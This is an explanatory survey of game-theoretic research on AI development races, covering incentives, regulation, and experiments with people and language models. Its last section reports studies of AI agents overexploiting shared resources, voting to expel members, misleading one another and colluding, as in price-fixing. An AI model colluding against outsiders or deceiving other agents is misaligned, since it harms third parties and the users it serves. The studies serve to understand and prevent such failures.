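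### Sanctions and rewards between developers

In the evolutionary race game, unsafe development spreads at risks between 33 and 78 percent, even though all developers would earn more if everyone were safe. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a way for safe developers to retaliate. A punisher always develops safely. After a rival has been unsafe, the punisher reduces the rival's speed by *s*ᵦ, which also reduces its own speed by *s*ₐ. It might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate.

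Suppose first that punishment slows both sides equally. The unsafe developer, with speed *s*, still wins, but in a race of *W* steps it now needs *r* = (*W* − *s*ₐ)/(*s* − *s*ₐ) rounds. Because the game measures payoffs per round, a later win is worth less. Copying favours punishers over unsafe developers if the risk *p* satisfies

*p* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

(The paper misprints 2*W*/*r* as 2*Wr*.) With *s* = 1.5 and *W* = 100, the threshold is 78 percent without punishment and 60 percent if both sides lose 1 unit of speed. If both lose 1.5 or more, neither ever finishes, and the threshold drops to 33 percent. Punishment can therefore work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas it must hurt the target far more than the punisher. But this depends on counting payoffs per round. If developers compared their total earnings from a race, a delay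 alone would not deter anyone.

Punishment that slows the unsafe developer much more than the punisher has the opposite problem. If it slows the punisher by 0.3 and the unsafe developer by 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5, and the punisher wins. Counting only the prize, a punisher then earns about 70 a round against an unsafe rival and 50 against a safe one. An unsafe developer earns nothing against a punisher and at most 75 against another unsafe developer. Copying favours punishers even when the risk is zero, although developers would then earn 75 each if all were unsafe and only 50 if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. These payoffs again leave out harm to the public.

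Punishers also don't keep unsafe developers out permanently. When all developers act safely, those who never punish earn as much as punishers, so they can spread by chance. Unsafe newcomers can then exploit them.

Safe developers can also reward each other, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If a reward speeds up the recipient by *s*ᵦ and slows the giver by *s*ₐ, copying favours rewarders over unsafe developers when *p* is above 1 − (1 + *s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ)/(3*s*). A reward that speeds up the recipient by 3 and slows the giver by 1.5 lowers the threshold from 78 to 44 percent, but one that slows the giver as much as it helps the recipient leaves the threshold unchanged. Rewarders stay rare because safe developers who accept help without giving any do better. Rewarders still make safety more common, because they displace unsafe developers before these free riders displace them.

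In simulations, punishment reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do in most of the dilemma zone. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient by much more. But rewards don't cause over-regulation when the risk is low, so Han and colleagues prefer them when the risk is unknown and prefer sanctions when it is clearly high.

### Pledges with penalties

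Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose punishing only developers that break a safety agreement. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement holds only if both sign. If one signs and then acts unsafely, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that openly refuses to sign is not punished for acting unsafely.

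When the risk is low, developers refuse to sign, and nobody punishes them. At higher risks, punishment matters less than the threat that a developer willing to sign will also be unsafe if the other refuses. Counting only the prize, two developers each earn 50 a round if they keep an agreement and 75(1 − *p*) if they have none. An open risk-taker never races against a developer willing to sign while that developer is being safe, so copying favours signing when 50 is more than 75(1 − *p*), which means a risk above 33 percent. Safety also becomes better for the developers as a group at that level of risk. A regulator therefore doesn't have to estimate the risk before deciding whether to intervene.

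Penalties are still needed against developers who sign and then cheat, and some cheating persists if punishment is inefficient. The White House accord of September 2026 has pledges but no announced penalties, so in this model it would leave honest signatories exposed to cheating by others.

The threat to act unsafely can also backfire, because if one developer refuses to sign, both race and endanger the public. The model covers only pairs of developers. In a larger group, if the agreement required every signature, one refusal would send everyone back to racing.

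### Paying for unsafe deployment

In Tan's model, the cost of a catastrophe cancels out because both states bear it. A penalty that only the deploying state pays does not. If that state must pay *F* when its system fails, it prefers leading to following only when the prize is above

(*I* + (1 − π)*F*)/π.

In the earlier example, with a deployment cost *I* of 1, a chance of safety π of 0.8 and a loss *D* of 20 for each state, the states rush to deploy for any prize above 1.25, although deployment benefits them jointly only if the prize is above 11.25. With a penalty of 40, they rush only for prizes above 11.25. The penalty has to be 2*D* because the deploying state must account for its rival's loss as well as its own.

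Tan concludes that the penalty eliminates the "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. This is true only if the loss is calculated without the penalty. The penalty lowers the payoff from leading, so the deploying state now breaks even at a prize of 16.25. At a prize of 12, it expects −3.4 from leading and −4 from following, so it still deploys at an expected loss to itself. The penalty does ensure that deployment is worthwhile for the two states together.

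A global catastrophe may leave no court to collect damages, so Tan wants developers to place a deposit with an independent custodian in advance. They would lose it if they deployed without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The formula above assumes that the state pays only if its system fails, which has a probability of 20 percent. If the state is certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 2(1 − π)*D* = 8 is enough, instead of 40.

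Even this smaller sum would be impossible to raise if *D* stood for the end of civilisation. Tan expects liability to work best for severe but survivable accidents, and notes that a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments. A state that expects total dominance from winning may consider the deposit worth paying. Between great powers, the scheme would also need a custodian that neither could overrule.

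### Sharing the prize

Tan's other proposal is to guarantee the runner-up a share of the prize. The share needed to prevent premature deployment is

*S* = (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*),

which is 44 percent in the example. If *D* is 100 instead of 20, it rises to 49 percent, so the worse the catastrophe, the closer the split must be to even. At this share, states deploy only if they expect to gain from it themselves, which liability did not achieve. The difficulty is that the winner must hand over almost half of what may be a decisive military advantage.

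Companies could make a similar promise about money. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, they commit to donating part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the one-shot race. The winner gives away a fraction τ of its prize. The number *w* measures how teams feel about the donation: at 0 they value it as much as keeping the money themselves, and at 1 they think it as bad as a catastrophe. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the teams behave as if their enmity *e* had fallen to

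*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

In the earlier example, the leader was 0.4 ahead, capabilities were public and *e* = 1, which gave a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe. If the teams have pledged half the prize and *w* is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.625, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.64, and the risk drops to 36 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 despite the donation, because a catastrophe is less likely. The other teams' payoffs rise from 0 to 0.19. A pledge of 71 percent makes the race completely safe and raises the leader's payoff to 0.71.

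A company gains more by signing when the race is more dangerous. With five teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, the risk is 75 percent when capabilities are public, and a team that does not yet know its position expects a payoff of 0.05. It would pledge its entire prize even if it thought the donation 95 percent as bad as a catastrophe, because the pledge would make the race completely safe. With two teams, it would do so even if it thought the donation 76 percent as bad.

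Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to leave the clause once they learn their positions. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains nothing from it and loses the money it donates. Companies therefore have a reason to sign early, before anyone has such a lead. To keep some from holding back while others sign, the clause could take effect only once all competitors have joined. A harder problem is that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

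### Weak standards can backfire

Governments can also set a minimum level of safety. Often one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that setting a minimum only for the second company can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest example, the general developer brings the product to safety level *x* at a cost of *x*². The specialist then raises it to *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². The product earns revenue of *y*, so customers pay for safety. Suppose the two companies split this revenue equally.

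Without regulation, each company receives half of what an extra unit of safety earns, so each adds safety until the next unit would cost it 0.5. This happens when each has contributed 0.25. The product reaches a level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the current 0.5. The general developer can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.240 to earn 0.245, just enough to keep it in business. The general developer earns 0.245 at no cost, and safety falls to 0.49.

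A lower minimum can reduce safety by more. The general developer prefers to invest nothing when half the minimum exceeds its original profit of 0.1875, so any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum below the unregulated level reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. If the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, then under a minimum of 0.49 the general developer gets 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

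A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety as long as the companies stay in the market. The regulator can also set a minimum for both companies. In the example, requiring 0.25 from the general developer, the level it would have provided anyway, is enough to stop it from shifting its work to the specialist. Minimums of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the final product double safety and raise each company's profit to 0.25. Without such rules, both companies do too little because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue. Each would do more if it could trust the other to do the same.

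The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that regulators can measure it. If customers pay little for protection against a catastrophe, safety will be low without regulation, and fewer minimum standards will backfire. A demanding minimum is then more likely to drive the companies out of the market.

### Compute prices and subsidies

A government that cannot measure safety might still influence the price of computing power. Developers need it for both performance and safety research, so a higher price could reduce either. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, doubling the amount used for each multiplies the odds that a developer avoids a disaster by

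2^(α − θβ),

where α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ is the size of the safety tax. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. The doubling multiplies the odds by 0.84 if θ is 1.5, and by 1.19 if θ is 0.5. More expensive computing power therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, it causes them to cut safety research that they would have done at a lower price.

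A subsidy for one developer can also help or harm. If it is so large that rivals can hardly compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about speed and spend heavily on safety. A moderate subsidy may only intensify the race. When one developer is twice as productive as the other and the safety tax is high, giving either one computing power at half price is worse than no subsidy.

Subsidising the developer that fears a disaster more can also be a mistake. Its less cautious rival may cut safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to compensate. Subsidising the less cautious developer reduces the pressure on it to cut safety, while the cautious developer sacrifices less safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that developers care about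 performance only as a way to win.

### Regulators, users and the press

All these policies assume that someone is willing to enforce them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) models regulators and users as players with their own interests. A developer earns 4 if users adopt its product, pays 0.5 to make it safe, and pays a fine of 1.5 if a regulator catches it being unsafe. The regulator also earns 4 from adoption, for instance through taxes. Enforcement costs it 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5 but brings a bonus from the government.

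If users always trust AI products, developers comply only when the chance of enforcement is at least one third. But if all developers comply, regulators save money by not enforcing the rules, which removes developers' reason to comply. The two sides are in balance when the share of unsafe developers is 0.5/(bonus − 0.5), where the bonus is the regulator's reward for catching offenders. The share is 50 percent with a bonus of 1.5 and 10 percent with a bonus of 5.5. No bonus brings it to zero, because regulators gain nothing from enforcement when every developer complies.

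The incentives improve if users can see whether a regulator enforces the rules and adopt AI only if it does. A lax regulator then loses the full 4 it would gain from adoption, so it enforces the rules even when there is nobody to punish, and developers comply. This fails if enforcement costs the regulator more than it gains from adoption. At a cost of 5, which Buscemi and colleagues also test, enforcing the rules on compliant developers leaves the regulator with a loss.

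*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, who inform users and can either investigate or guess. If a guess is wrong with probability *q*, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than *q* times the sum of the reward for a correct report and the penalty for a wrong one. Commentators who investigate developers can substitute for regulators, because an unsafe developer then sells nothing, but they also remove the regulator's reason to enforce the rules. If they investigate regulators instead, developers comply only when the fine is larger than the cost of safety. In both cases, commentators can warn only about dangers that an investigation can uncover.

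In both papers, the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large also play the roles. In Buscemi and colleagues' one-shot games without information about regulators, GPT-4o agents playing users usually refused to trust AI, whereas the evolutionary model mostly predicts trusting users, unsafe developers and lax regulators. When trust depended on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o agents moved towards trust, enforcement and safe development, but Mistral Large agents showed little trust. Since the result depends on which model plays, it is weak evidence about how real regulators and users would behave.

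### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | What somebody must observe | What somebody must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions between developers | unsafe work during the race | a loss of speed for the offender |
| Pledges | who has signed and who cheats | a penalty for cheats only |
| Deposits | whether a system has a valid safety certificate | loss of the deposit |
| Shared prize or windfall clause | the winner's gains | payment by the winner |
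| Minimum standards | the safety of the general model and of the final product | both companies' compliance |
| Compute prices | who buys computing power | the price, including a ban on resale |
| Conditional trust | whether regulators do their job | nothing, if users are free to refuse |

Deposits and minimum standards depend on a reliable test of safety, which is hardest to design for a catastrophe that has never happened. A shared prize needs no such test, but somebody has to collect from the winner when it is at its most powerful. A deposit is easier to enforce because the custodian already has the money. Computing power is easier to observe than safety, but a government would need an estimate of θ to know whether to raise or lower its price. Enforcing pledges requires knowing who has broken them, and evaluators inside the laboratories could provide some of that information if they were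 free to report a breach quickly.

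## Race games played by people and language models

Nearly all the results so far follow from assumptions about how developers behave. Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of these assumptions by paying volunteers to play a race game. The volunteers chose the unsafe option more than half the time, and about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although in theory that difference should strongly affect their choices.

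### What the theory predicts

Two players each run a company, and in every round each chooses safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth on has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds.

In each round, players earn 1 point each if both are safe and 2 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk *p* multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe. The loser always keeps its points.

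Suppose players can only be always safe or always unsafe. Over nine rounds they can expect:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Two safe players, for example, each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize. Both being safe is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires a maximum risk of at least 51.5 percent. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, which requires a maximum risk of at most 92.1 percent. Below 51.5 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe, and above 92.1 percent, it is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria.

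Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. At 10 percent, two unsafe players earn 61.2 each, slightly more than two safe ones, so the players have no reason to want restraint. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a trust problem, but the two levels require very different amounts of trust. A player should be safe at 60 percent only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough. (If players can also copy their rival's last move, always being safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three levels, as described earlier.)

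### What people did

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions, that people would make safer choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that attitude to risk would influence how often people chose to be unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 55.8 percent of the time at the 60 percent level and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent level. Their choices among six gambles before the race did not predict how they played.

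Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent level later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. At this level, 64 percent of choices were unsafe, more than at the other two levels, but the difference was barely significant. However, 69 percent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group at the 60 percent level. In a regression that adjusts for nationality and accounts for the pairing of players, the difference is no longer significant.

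The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing the main results, so the findings need confirmation in new data.

The clearest pattern is that players are more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent makes one. In the most detailed regression, an unsafe move by the opponent raises the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 65 percent. In the kind of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by only a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

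Even a strong association would not prove that people were reacting to their opponents. A participant who usually makes unsafe moves may provoke an opponent into doing the same. The opponent's last move then predicts the participant's next one, although the participant would have made that move anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects.

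The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. If both players were safe in the previous round, being a step further behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant if the regression leaves out the participant's first move. After a round in which the participant was unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that assumes the same effect in every situation, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this is not significant either.

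A player's position should matter even to someone who doesn't fear losing, because the risk of an unsafe choice depends on it. An unsafe choice always earns 1.4 points more than a safe one in the current round. A player who is certain to lose gets these points without risking a setback. For a player who is certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, one more unsafe choice adds 6.7 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 points. The average loss is about 7 points, far more than the 1.4 gained.

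People who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later. Their odds of doing so were 34 percent higher in a regression that left out the events of the previous round. In the most detailed regression, the odds were 24 percent higher, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The first choice may influence the rest of the race, or some people may be less cautious throughout.

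### Can a language model follow the game?

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, reports on the same game with language models as players. A program keeps the score and gives each model the current position, and the model returns a move. Because a model can always produce a valid move, even if it cannot predict the consequences, the researchers separately tested whether it could recall the rules, keep track of a race and work out payoffs.

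They put 41 questions, in several versions, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024, and collected 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers, percent |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100 |
| Recall a rule | 97.4 |
| Work out the final score | 53.3 |
| Reconstruct the current position | 37.0 |
| Update the position after a move | 22.2 |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7 |

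A model can recall a rule by finding a sentence in its instructions, but choosing well takes several steps of arithmetic. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and a player has been unsafe in two of four rounds against a rival who was always safe. The player has 5 steps and 6.8 points, and the rival has 4 steps. If the next round is the last and the rival is safe again, the player wins whatever it does. Another unsafe choice would bring its total to 109.2 with a setback risk of 36 percent, for an expected payoff of 69.9. A safe choice would bring its total to 107.8 with a risk of 24 percent, for an expected payoff of 81.9. A model that can recall every rule but doesn't update the risk will compare only the totals, and the unsafe total is 1.4 points higher.

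Showing Qwen the result of the calculation raised its accuracy from 52 to 76 percent. When it was also given a card listing the immediate consequences of each move, its unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Hardly any first moves changed, so most of the difference built up as the races went on.

The wording also affected Qwen's play. Pham and colleagues described the same game to Qwen through eight different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, six of the stories changed the model's play by up to 34 percentage points compared with a neutral description, but none did when Q meant safe. The researchers did not test both codes on exactly the same races, so the letters may not fully explain the difference. Qwen also updated the position correctly only 12.5 percent of the time in this version,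 so it is hard to call its moves a strategy.

Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether a model understands the game before interpreting its behaviour, but the table reports these checks only for Qwen. Their main comparison with people uses seven other models, most of them much newer. These models may track the game far better, but the study does not establish whether they do.

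### How the models played

The seven models each produced 60 records of play, with copies of the same model racing each other. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds for the players whose averages the paper reports individually:

| Player | Unsafe choices, percent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 |
| People | 56 |
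| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average. The models also differ in how they respond to risk. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level, while Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe rate fell from 100 percent at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest level and almost never at the highest, and its average of 33 percent suggests that it was mostly safe at the middle level. This pattern is close to the better equilibrium of the two-strategy game at each level. A simple habit of avoiding large risks would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that the model worked out the equilibrium.

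People varied much more than any single model. The researchers used a program to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People's sequences fell into all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Many copies of one model therefore cannot stand in for a varied group of people, even if their average behavior matches.

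The researchers also trained a statistical model for each population to predict the next move. The opponent's last move carried 48 percent of the weight in the predictions for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which most resembled them. The gap between the players carried the most weight for GPT-5-nano (44 percent), and the risk level carried the most for two of the Gemini models (35 and 40 percent). But human choices were hard to predict. With safe and unsafe choices weighted equally, the predictions were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

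Instructions about character had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues described the head of a company as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. The share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the most risk-loving description than under the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's taste for risk, measured with gambles, had almost no relation to how they played. These results are not comparable, because the description tells a model how to behave, whereas the gambles measure a preference that a person already has.

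GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano's choices were unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano's 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model became steadily less safe as rivals were added. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk level and group size was tested in only ten races.

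In these larger races, GPT-5-nano with no description of character was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which is consistent with an effect of falling behind. When the instructions described a head who liked risk, the order reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happens because unsafe moves are faster, so the players in front tend to be those that were already taking more risks. The same problem affects any estimate of the effect of position from ordinary play, including the human data. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to assign some players a lead at random.

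### Role-play with experts

In *Intelligence Rising*, a board game about the future of AI, teams of players represent countries such as the United States and China and developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a typical session, which has four teams and lasts four to five hours. The designers have tried to shorten the game, but one of them, Ross Gruetzemacher, told Axios that a much shorter version "just doesn't work".

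Players in such a game face choices that the two-button race leaves out, but the results are harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on the organisers' experience to look for recurring patterns in 43 games run over four years. These patterns can suggest what a formal model should include, but they depend on what the organisers noticed and on the rules they wrote. To tell which feature of a game produced a pattern, researchers would need to compare games that differ only in that feature.

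The RAND Corporation runs shorter exercises about crises. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of the participants' combined time. That is about six runs per scenario, too few to estimate how often a government would choose one response over another. RAND instead uses them because, as *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains, games help when researchers don't yet know which factors matter in a problem.

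Their report covers four runs of one scenario, in which 10 to 16 participants usually play senior American officials during a massive cyberattack. The officials learn only in the second half that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed the attack on China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they made it a priority to find out quickly who was behind it. A state that mistook an accident for a rival's attack could retaliate against a country that had kept its side of an agreement. This problem does not arise in the race games, because each player always knows who did what.

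### From players to laboratories

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people act less safely. Some participants might have taken the same risks alone. Testing this would require a comparison group with the same payoffs and risks but no rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the risk, not the competition.

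Also, a setback in the experiment hurts only the winner. In most models in the earlier sections, a catastrophe harms the losers too, and in some a trailing developer can cause one. A laboratory that fears that it or a rival will lose control of an AI system has a reason for caution that a trailing player lacks, so the experiment may exaggerate how reckless laboratories become when they fall behind. But a company whose accident would mainly hurt outsiders might take more risks than the participants did, because it would bear little of the damage.

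The stakes were small, with a prize of £2 and maximum earnings of £5 on top of a fixed £2. Participants played one race against a stranger they would never meet again, and had no reputation to protect. Companies have boards, lawyers and investors, and they deal with the same competitors for years. This could make them more careful, but investors may also press them to move faster. Unlike real developers, participants could see each other's moves and progress after every round. They still made unsafe choices more than half the time, so good monitoring alone did not produce restraint in a game where half a step could decide the whole prize.

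The instructions told participants that they were competing for "technological supremacy" and labelled the two options SAFE and UNSAFE. The talk of supremacy may encourage people to race, while the labels may discourage them. Since Fernández Domingos and Han used only one wording, they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the payoffs. The experiments with Qwen show how much wording can change a language model's choices, but not how much it changes people's choices.

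The players' lack of response to risk has clearer consequences for the models than the other results. Many of the policies described earlier move a payoff past a threshold at which developers should switch to being careful. In the experiment's two-strategy game, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cut the trust needed for safe play from 68 to 3 percent, but behaviour stayed the same. A regulator that relies on a fine set just above the theoretical threshold is therefore assuming that laboratories calculate better than the volunteers did, which may be true of laboratories with professional analysts.

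Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing monitoring, binding commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments. We would learn more about a race to dangerous AI from these experiments if a setback could wipe out both players' earnings, whoever caused it.

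## Cooperation, conflict and collusion among AI agents

In the race experiments, language models stood in for developers. AI agents also deal with one another directly, for example when two competing shops use AI agents to set prices. In the games below, the players are the AI systems themselves.

### Safe alone, harmful together

Hammond and colleagues base their three failure modes on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these failures come from what the agents are trying to achieve. Seven risk factors can contribute to any of the three:

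- information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't, and can mislead it
- network effects: a small change in one agent or link alters the behaviour of the whole group
- selection pressures: training, or users' choices between agents, favours harmful behaviour
- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops
- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or bind themselves to dangerous threats
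- emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has
- multi-agent security: groups of agents give attackers new opportunities.

An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. A test of that assistant alone would show that it serves its user well. If everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table. Making each agent faithful to its own user doesn't settle conflicts between users or protect outsiders when the users all gain at the outsiders' expense.

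A classification cannot predict when these failures will happen. For instance, it doesn't identify which rules of interaction are enough to produce collusion, as *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Simulations of whole populations have a related weakness, because many possible causes act at once. The paper recommends changing one condition at a time, such as what the agents can see or the order in which they act. The most informative experiments below do this.

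### Sharing a fishery

Shared resources are a classic source of conflict. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) let five agents fish in a simulated lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

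The agents can take 10 tons each forever, because the 50 tons they leave behind grow back to 100. If one agent takes 12 and the others keep taking 10, the fish stock falls to 96 tons, then 88, 72 and 40, and the fifth catch empties the lake. By then the greedy agent has caught at most 60 tons, half of what it would have caught in a year by taking 10 tons each time.

An agent may still overfish if it expects others to do so. A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons a month later, but if all five agents share them equally, the one that held back gets only 0.4 tons. After *k* months its share is 2ᵏ/5 tons, so it needs three months to get more than the ton it gave up, provided nobody else catches the fish first. A sole owner of the lake would have more after one month.

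Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did. Removing the monthly discussion raised overuse by about a fifth in the more successful models. Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents lowered the survival rate from 53 to 33 percent.

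Some of these failures were errors of reasoning rather than greed. When models were asked to choose a sustainable catch without a group around them, even the best did so at most 30 percent of the time. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount lengthened survival by four months on average. The reminder was based on the moral principle of asking "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly with the arithmetic.

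In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) repeated the fishery simulation with eight newer models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families. In this version, each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out if it cannot cover a shortfall from savings. The agents can also write laws as short computer programs, which a checker tests before the group votes. Once passed, a law runs automatically and can limit catches, move savings or expel a member.

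When the lake could feed everyone, groups with laws got through all 12 rounds without starvation in 75 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent for groups without them. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five, laws hardly helped, and 2.5 percent of groups avoided starvation.

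Removing one agent would have solved the problem, and the measure would still have counted the group as a success. Agents often proposed laws to do this, but the laws passed only 1.6 percent of the time when a test run named the agent to be expelled. In a controlled test, Rehm presented one such law in two forms. Models approved it 8 percent of the time when the test run named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The gap remained even though most voters who saw the law's full code could describe the removal in their own words.

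Voting can only partly explain why these groups fail to save themselves, although Rehm concludes that it, not a lack of ideas, is the obstacle. When a single agent could pass laws without a vote, every expulsion law took effect, but only 15 percent of groups avoided starvation. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the share to 27.5 percent, mostly without expelling anyone. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised it to the same level, but every successful group expelled a member, so groups with the same success rate can treat their members very differently.

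*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments on such dilemmas in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

### Two-by-two games with high stakes

*GT-HARMBENCH*, by Cobben and colleagues, contains 1,535 scenarios based on six games, each with two players who have two choices. A language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios by turning catalogued AI risks into first-person stories, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. It also assigned payoffs to the four possible outcomes and filtered out scenarios that were unrealistic or did not fit the intended game. Two people independently sorted a sample of 30 scenarios by game and agreed on 26.

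The researchers gave the stories to 15 models, without the numerical payoffs, and paired each model with a copy of itself. On average, the models reached the result with the highest total payoff 61 percent of the time:

| Game | Average, percent | Lowest and highest model, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 2 and 98 |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 47 | 23 and 68 |
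| Stag hunt | 57 | 20 and 85 |
| Chicken | 77 | 36 and 92 |
| Coordination (both only need to match) | 80 | 50 and 92 |
| No conflict (the same choice is best for both) | 100 | 96 and 100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperated and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. Models cooperated more in chicken, where joint aggression leads to the worst result for both players. Pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most. The scores count only the two players' payoffs. Two sellers who fixed prices would get full marks on a benchmark that rewards high joint payoffs, so a high score is not always good for outsiders.

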